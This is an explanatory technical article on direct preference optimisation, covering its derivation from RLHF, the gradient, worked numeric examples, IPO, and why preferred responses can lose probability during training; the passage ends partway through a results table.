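# Direct preference optimisation and its stability under gated or constrained rewards

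## How DPO trains a model from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a single supervised loss much like that of a two-way classifier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train the first generation of chat assistants.

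A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, which researchers call a policy. The probabilities of whole responses are tiny, so calculations use their logarithms. A log-probability of −40 is ordinary for a short answer.

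### The procedure DPO replaced

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard RLHF pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sample several responses to each prompt, ask people to rank them, and use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that scores each response to predict which one people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses that score well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) this way, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models that had only been pretrained.

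To turn rankings into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

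where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the prediction unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on that fact.

The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

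The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

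Text consists of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot directly differentiate the average reward with respect to the policy's parameters. The standard workaround was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and makes small, bounded updates. PPO also requires a critic, another network that predicts the expected reward, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists its memory and computing demands among the reasons researchers looked for alternatives. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the PPO stage took 60. PPO training was also unreliable, as policies sometimes learned to exploit errors in the reward model or began to produce less varied responses.

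### From the objective to the loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Let $\rho_\pi(x,y)$ stand for the difference $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the response's log-ratio. The KL term is the average of this quantity, so everything fits under one expectation:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,y) - \beta\, \rho_\pi(x,y) \big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

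$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{s(x,y)} \right], \qquad s(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The one obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all responses, does not equal 1. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper distribution, at the cost of an extra term $-\log Z(x)$ that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

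$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, where $\beta$ sets how sharp the reweighting is. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better one by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, by 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

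Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but could not easily use it, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy's log-ratio:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

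The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains only two policies. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, and choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded preferences most probable, gives the DPO loss for a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$:

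$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta\, \big[ \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l) \big] \Big).$$

Here $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio for the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$. It is positive if the response is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. The difference in square brackets is the margin, $m$, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. Beta times a log-ratio is the response's implicit reward, the score implied by the policy's own probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. This is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

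Restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each set of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. They also derived a version of DPO for rankings of more than two responses.

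The loss takes about four lines of code. Training involves no sampling from the policy, no reward model and no critic. Because the reference model is frozen, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that this cuts peak memory by about half.

DPO is equivalent to RLHF at the optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy is flexible enough to reach the solution. This equivalence does not describe how the policy changes during training on a finite set of pairs, which depends on the gradient.

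### The gradient and its shared weight

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. With $u = \beta m$, and with the reference model's terms dropping out because its parameters never change, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big[ g_w - g_l \big].$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities under the policy. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the first term in the bracket raises the preferred response's log-probability and the second lowers the rejected response's. Both terms have the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the margin $m$ is zero and the weight is $\beta/2$. The weight climbs towards $\beta$ if the policy ranks the pair badly wrong,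 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already separates well have less and less influence.

The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, DPO becomes an older method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one at a constant rate, with no reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues used unlikelihood training to summarise Reddit posts, the model produced long strings of the word "when". They blamed the unconstrained push to make rejected responses less likely. The weight in DPO restrains that push, though it shrinks both terms together and never reaches exactly zero.

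Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC-HF), another method from about the same time that avoids reinforcement learning, has two features that the DPO loss lacks. As Liu and colleagues present it, its ranking term penalises a pair only until the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by a fixed amount $\delta$. A second term directly raises the likelihood of a good response.

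### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and that some training steps have changed the log-probabilities of one pair as follows.

| | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −40 | −41 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Rejected response | −42 | −48 | −6 | −0.6 |

The margin is now $-1 - (-6) = 5$, so $\beta m = 0.5$. Before training, the margin was 0 and the loss was $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. The loss has since fallen to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The gradient weight has fallen from 0.05 to $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.5) = 0.038$, about three quarters of its original value.

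The loss has fallen and the margin has grown, so the run looks successful on a typical training dashboard. But the preferred response has lost one unit of log-probability, which makes it $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times as likely as before. The margin grew only because the rejected response fell much further, to about one four-hundredth of its earlier probability. Researchers call such a fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. It also occurs in real training runs. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert points to a DPO run on the one-billion-parameter model Olmo 1B in which the preferred response's log-probability drifts down while the margin widens.

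The same pair shows how $\beta$ affects training. With $\beta = 0.5$ and identical log-probabilities, $\beta m$ would be 2.5, the loss would be 0.079, and the weight would be 15% of its starting value instead of 76%. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss flatten out at a smaller margin, so the policy tends to stay near its reference, while a smaller $\beta$ keeps the weight high for longer. Lambert describes the resulting distance from the reference as static, meaning that the data and the chosen $\beta$ fix the solution in advance, whereas reinforcement learning remeasures the KL penalty on each new batch of samples. This describes the solution, but how far a particular run moves from the reference also depends on its learning rate and number of steps.

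Values of $\beta$ from different projects are hard to compare. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) covers runs on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's commercial DPO service, with $\beta$ from 2 down to 0.05. It reports $1/\beta$, so larger numbers mean stronger preference pressure. Some recent recipes set $\beta$ to 5, which is less cautious than it looks because they average the log-ratio over the tokens of a response instead of summing it. For two responses of 1,000 tokens each, a $\beta$ of 5 on the average is the same as 0.005 on the sum.

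### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. In the most controlled task, models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method obtained at each KL distance from the reference model. The classifier also labelled the preference pairs, six for each of 25,000 review openings. Over 22 runs with different settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL distance, even when PPO received the classifier's true scores and DPO had only the comparisons.

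GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%, both at sampling temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's quality fell steeply and DPO's fell much less. Human raters who compared DPO summaries (temperature 0.25) with PPO's best chose DPO 58% of the time. For the same pairing, GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when its instructions asked for concision and 47% when they did not. That seven-point difference from the prompt alone makes DPO's four-point lead in the main comparison look small. The gap was wider on news articles, which neither policy had trained on, where DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

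The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the test data. It roughly matched best-of-128 sampling, which needs far more computation because it generates 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The researchers compared DPO with PPO only indirectly, using best-of-128 as a stand-in, because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned base model.

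These results established that DPO worked and took little compute, but not that it beats well-tuned reinforcement learning. Later controlled comparisons, which Lambert reviews, put DPO slightly behind. DPO's win rate in dialogue also fell a little late in training. The researchers asked, but did not settle, whether this was over-optimisation, in which training a policy too far on an imperfect signal lowers its true quality.

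### DPO beside reinforcement learning in 2026

Developers took some months to adopt DPO. According to Lambert, they didn't find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates, until autumn 2023, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made DPO the default for open work. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) in six rounds of filtering responses with a reward model, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no online reinforcement learning. Later that year, Tülu 3 set an order that many open projects still follow: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematics answer or runs tests on code.

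Frontier developers have since shifted their emphasis away from DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change to DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage of post-training. By 2026 several leading developers were training ten or more specialist models and distilling them into one. In this method, the final model generates text and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra were both trained this way, and the survey's outline of each recipe includes no DPO stage.

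DPO is now used mostly as a short middle stage in training open and smaller models. The Allen Institute for AI applies it to its Olmo 3 models between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and *WildTrace* (2026), which reproduces that sequence as a research testbed, trains the DPO stage for a single epoch. A newer example is the one-billion-parameter mathematics model in *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), released in November. After distilling a larger model's solutions into it, the team ran one epoch of DPO with the averaged log-ratio, making 140 updates of 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs in all. In each pair, the preferred solution came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of that size, with no human comparing the responses. The team then did three reinforcement learning runs, totalling 461 updates.

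The choice between the methods depends partly on what can be checked. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference tuning, which learns taste from a learned judge, from reinforcement learning against a program that can mark an answer right or wrong. His pipeline for a web-browsing agent allows for both, with DPO on pairs drawn from safety guardrails' verdicts before the reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

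### Stability and gates

A DPO run is stable if continued training does not lower the probability of the preferred responses, move the policy far from its reference model, or reduce the quality of what it writes. A run can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a policy can write better answers even as it loses probability on the preferred responses in its training data, or write worse ones while keeping that probability. The worked example shows why a growing margin does not guarantee any of the three conditions, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) makes the same point by measuring where the probability goes.

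A gate is a factor or rule that lets a training signal through, weakens it or blocks it. A hard gate is all-or-nothing, and a soft gate varies smoothly. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in ordinary DPO acts somewhat like a soft gate, but it depends only on the margin and scales down both halves of the gradient together. Mouiche and Bahi add a separate gate for the rejected response, computed from the policy's token probabilities. This gate is near 1 while the rejected response is still fairly likely, and falls once the response is so improbable that lowering its probability further achieves little.

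Other gates take their value from a score produced outside the policy, such as a reward model's rating, a safety classifier's output or the result of an answer check. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-preparation library that includes a hard gate of this type. A classifier scores each training example for toxicity. The library accepts examples that score below one threshold, rejects those above a second, higher threshold, and can send those in between to a judge model.

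The errors a gate can catch depend on where its value comes from. A gate computed from the policy's own probabilities needs no second model and can adjust at every training step, but it does not measure response quality, so it treats a dangerous answer and a dull one the same if they are equally improbable. An external score can distinguish the two, but it also brings the scorer's mistakes into training. If the score is used only to filter data before training, it cannot respond when the policy later becomes less likely to produce the preferred responses.

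## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

The DPO loss for a preference pair depends on the policy only through a single number, the margin $m$. Two policies with the same margins therefore have the same loss, even if they generate very different text. We can see how much freedom this leaves by ignoring the training process and treating the loss as a fixed function to minimise over every policy that a very flexible model could represent.

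### Scaling both responses together

Multiplying the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by the same factor $c$ leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because each log-ratio changes by $\log c$ and the two changes cancel in the margin. In the worked example above, the policy gave the two responses log-probabilities of −41 and −48, for a loss of 0.474. If both log-probabilities fell by 10, each response would be about 22,000 times less likely, but the loss would still be 0.474.

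The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1, so if the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses falls, the difference goes to other responses. For example, if a prompt has only three possible responses and one never appears in the preference data, that response gains whatever combined probability the other two lose.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Absent from data | Margin | KL from reference |
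|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Policy B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.23 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, policies A and B both have a DPO loss of 0.640. Policy B gives the absent response 92% of the time, and its loss is the same whether that response is excellent or gibberish. The RLHF objective would distinguish between the two policies, because the reward model scores the absent response and policy B's KL divergence is about twelve times as large.

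More comparisons would narrow the set of policies that minimise the loss. If the data linked every response that the reference model can produce, the margins and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 would together determine the whole policy. But a typical dataset has only two responses per prompt.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the summed probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually declined during DPO training. Earlier work had attributed such drift to DPO's reliance on a fixed dataset. *Rethinking DPO* argues that the form of the loss is also responsible, because policies that shift probability to other responses are valid solutions to it. The decline doesn't establish that probability moved to bad responses, since some may have gone to good paraphrases of the preferred response, which are usually absent from the dataset too. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues,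 2025) derives the same DPO loss from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.

### Pairs that always get the same label

Now suppose that many people compare the same two responses, and a fraction $p$ of them prefer $y_w$. The average loss is

$$-\,p \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta m),$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m) = p$, that is, at the margin

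$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the best margin is 4.1 if 60% of people prefer $y_w$, 13.9 if 80% do, and 46 if 99% do. If everyone does, there is no best margin, because only the first term remains, and $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$ keeps falling toward zero as $m$ grows, without reaching it.

The preferred response can contribute only a limited amount to this growth, because its probability can't exceed 1. In the worked example, the reference model gave it a log-probability of −40, so its log-ratio can't exceed 40. The rejected response's log-probability has no lower limit, so the margin can grow indefinitely, but only if the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

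Preference labels are usually one-sided. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public preference datasets contain one pair per prompt and one label per pair, so the recorded preference is 100% regardless of what a larger group of people would have chosen. A few extra labels would only partly fix this. If 80% of people prefer a response, three independent annotators will still be unanimous 52% of the time.

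Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, worked out which policies minimise the DPO loss, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every response. Under those assumptions, a policy minimises the loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response some probability above zero, however small. It can therefore minimise the loss while putting almost all its probability on text found nowhere in the dataset. Real language models share parameters between responses, so this result shows what the loss permits but does not predict where a given training run will end. Fisch and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that real datasets have one or a few labels per pair, while models have billions of parameters.

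Raising $\beta$ does not remove the problem. It makes the loss on a one-sided pair flatten out at a smaller margin, but the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows. Hu and colleagues showed that with one label per pair, the minimisers do not depend on the reference model for any positive $\beta$. The same holds for f-DPO, variants that replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance. Theoretical work on DPO often has to rule out this problem by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), for example, considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that some policy attains the minimum.

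### Why the KL penalty need not bind

Liu and colleagues describe the KL constraint as built into the DPO loss through the reference model. The derivation does build it in, but the constraint has an effect only while the rewards are finite. If the policy eliminates a response that has probability $q$ under the reference model, and redistributes that probability proportionally among all other responses, the KL divergence is $-\log(1-q)$. This is 0.69 for a response that the reference model produced half the time, and almost zero for a typical long answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always loses has a reward infinitely far below its rival's, so the gain from eliminating it is infinite and outweighs the finite KL penalty for any $\beta$. DPO then still solves the RLHF problem correctly, but with infinite rewards.

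Developers using RLHF fit the reward model with the same logistic loss, often to the same one-sided labels, so the best-fitting reward gap would also be infinite. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) observe that this does not happen in practice, because developers regularise reward models and the models underfit the data. Once the developer freezes the reward model, every gap is finite. A gap of 3 gives an optimal margin of $3/\beta$, which is 30 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 6 with $\beta = 0.5$, so $\beta$ again controls the margin. The reward model also scores responses outside the pair, whether accurately or not, and this removes the freedom to scale the probabilities of both responses together. Fisch and colleagues use these finite scores as training targets for the policy, one of several repairs that rely on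 an external score.

$\beta$ matters in practice because DPO runs also stop short of the minimum. Asadi and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model with several values of $\beta$, sampled 32 responses to each test prompt, and found that larger values gave smaller KL divergences. A simple calculation suggests one reason. If each step moves the margin in proportion to the gradient weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, the margin eventually grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, divided by $\beta$. It never stops growing, but a larger $\beta$ leaves it smaller when training ends. Training ten times as long adds about 23 units to the margin with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 4.6 with $\beta = 0.5$.

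Hu and colleagues conclude from this that if early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the limits of the model keep the policy near its reference, then DPO is no longer equivalent to RLHF, because the proof of equivalence assumes an unrestricted search over policies. They give a case with two equally likely responses and $\beta = 1$, where RLHF minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal policy and DPO minimises it in the opposite direction. Both methods reach the ideal policy when unrestricted, but they can reach different policies under a restriction. In a small simulation, the gap between the two policies widened as the researchers strengthened a penalty resembling weight decay. They accept that DPO often works well, but think its success needs an explanation other than its derivation from RLHF.

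The loss also leaves the meaning of $\beta$ open. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the $\beta$ in the loss is the KL coefficient divided by a measure of annotator noise that the usual derivation sets to 1. A strong penalty with noisy annotators can therefore produce the same loss as a weak penalty with consistent ones.

### IPO and its finite target

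Azar and colleagues traced the missing optimum to the Bradley-Terry step, which converts a chance of winning into a reward. To show this, they wrote a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of the responses in the comparison data, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of winning. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to this quantity. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, and raising it from there to 100% adds an infinite amount. The objective thus rewards tiny improvements in nearly settled comparisons more than large improvements in close ones.

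Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$. A response's reward is then its win rate $w(y)$ against responses from $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1 and requires no Bradley-Terry assumption. The formula for the best policy is the same as in RLHF, with $w$ in place of $r$, so the ideal margin between two responses is

$$m(y,y') = \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\beta}.$$

It can never exceed $1/\beta$. IPO trains the policy by regression, penalising the squared distance between the actual margin and this ideal one. The win rates are unknown, but Azar and colleagues proved that, for responses drawn independently from $\mu$, a developer can replace the difference in win rates with the recorded label (1 if the first response won, 0 if it lost). This changes the average loss only by a constant. Each pair supplies two such terms. Taken with the winner first, its target is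 $1/\beta$, and taken with the loser first, its target is 0. Averaging the two gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(m - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2},$$

and dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The target margin is therefore $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 1 with $\beta = 0.5$. The table compares the two losses with $\beta = 0.1$. The slope is the change in loss per unit of margin, so training widens the margin where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive.

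| Margin | DPO loss | DPO slope | IPO loss | IPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.050 | 25 | −10 |
| 5 | 0.474 | −0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.127 | −0.012 | 225 | +30 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | −0.000005 | 9,025 | +190 |

The two losses can be compared by the signs of their slopes, but not by their sizes. At a margin of 5, DPO still pushes the responses apart, while IPO has stopped. At 20, IPO pulls them back together. IPO also responds less sharply to agreement among annotators. Its best margin is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ gives 1, 3 and 5 for 60%, 80% and 100% agreement. DPO's best margin is 4.1 at 60%, 13.9 at 80% and unbounded at 100%.

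*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO and IPO in one family of losses that apply a convex function to $\beta m$. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO a squared loss, and SLiC a hinge loss, which is flat beyond its threshold. The paper's version of IPO sets the target for $m$ at $1/\beta$, twice the original, so a value of $\beta$ copied from one paper to another may not have the same effect.

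Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. With two responses that start out equally likely, one of which always wins, DPO's solution produces the winner 100% of the time at every $\beta$. IPO's solution produces it 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 62% with $\beta = 1$, and approaches an even split as $\beta$ grows. With three responses ranked by three comparisons, DPO produced only the top response after 18,000 training steps at every $\beta$ they tried, while a strong penalty kept IPO from doing so. They also argue that DPO more often fails in the reverse way on real data, eliminating a response because it has no recorded win, since most responses appear only once or twice. They left language models to later work, and Tang and colleagues later found that policies trained with IPO also improve and then deteriorate during training.

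### What a finite target does not settle

IPO gives one-sided pairs a finite solution and makes $\beta$ effective again, but its target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach this target exactly and still rank the rejected response higher. This happens when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one by more than $1/(2\beta)$. For example, suppose the reference log-probabilities are −50 for the preferred response and −40 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, zero IPO loss narrows the gap from 10 to 5, so the rejected response is still about 148 times as likely as the preferred one.

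Another limit, shared by DPO and IPO, is that the best margin depends on how often people chose each response but not on whether the reference model already reflects that choice. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and the reference model already gives it odds of 4 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's solution raises the odds to 16 to 1 and IPO's to 5.4 to 1. Hu and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad class containing both methods can improve the policy elsewhere without disturbing it where the reference model is already right. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues want a policy whose odds match people's preferences, whereas RLHF is designed to move beyond those odds towards the highest reward.

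The IPO loss also stays the same when both responses' probabilities are scaled by the same factor. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near the reference model's ratio without keeping either probability near its own reference value. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a single solution requires the comparisons to cover every response the reference model can produce, and they show in an appendix that infinitely many solutions appear once one response is missing. In the three-response example above, with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that gives the preferred response 90% and the rejected one 0.6% has zero IPO loss, and so does a policy that gives them 14.8% and 0.1% and puts the other 85% on the response that nobody compared.

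## Why the preferred response can lose probability

The DPO loss allows the probability of preferred responses to fall but does not require it. Every DPO step pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, so the reason for a fall is not obvious. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement for this fall and measured it by the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset.

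### One token and freely adjustable logits

Suppose that each response is a single token and that the model stores a separate adjustable number, a logit $z_y$, for every token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The two tokens' softmax probabilities have the same denominator, so $\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l) = z_w - z_l$. The gradient of this difference is +1 on the preferred logit, −1 on the rejected logit and 0 on all others. A DPO step therefore adds $s$ to the preferred logit, subtracts $s$ from the rejected one and leaves the others unchanged. The preferred token must become more probable, because its logit is the only one that rises.

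For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the second is preferred and the last is rejected, a step with $s = 1$ changes these to 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003. For a very small step, the preferred token's log-probability rises at the rate $1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$, which is never negative.

Razin and colleagues proved that the same holds for a full language model if training changes only its output layer. Likelihood displacement must therefore come from something this simple case leaves out. The two candidates are the parameters that tokens share and the fact that most responses have more than one token.

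### Shared parameters

A language model first converts the prompt and any text so far into a hidden embedding $h$, a long list of numbers. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_y$, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product $W_y \cdot h$. The gap between the two logits is now $(W_w - W_l) \cdot h$. Training can widen it by changing the unembeddings or by changing $h$. If a step changes both, the logit of token $j$ moves, to a first approximation, by

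$$\Delta z_j = s\,\Big[\, c_j \lVert h \rVert^2 + W_j \cdot (W_w - W_l) \Big],$$

where $c_j$ is +1 for the preferred token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for any other. The $c_j$ part is the update from the simple case. The other part appears because $h$ moves in the direction $W_w - W_l$, and every token's logit depends on $h$. Any token whose unembedding points in that direction gains, even if it appears in neither response.

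A toy model shows how the preferred response can lose probability. The model has three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Never", and should learn to prefer "No" to "Never". Their unembeddings are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 1) for "Never", so the first coordinate measures how affirmative a word is. Only the hidden embedding can change, and it starts at (0, 2). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 0), which is also the unembedding of "Yes".

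| Distance moved by $h$ | Margin | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The margin grows throughout. "No" gains at first, as "Never" loses probability, but then "Yes" overtakes both.

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

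| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "Yes" with a leading space |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | "Yes" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
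| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

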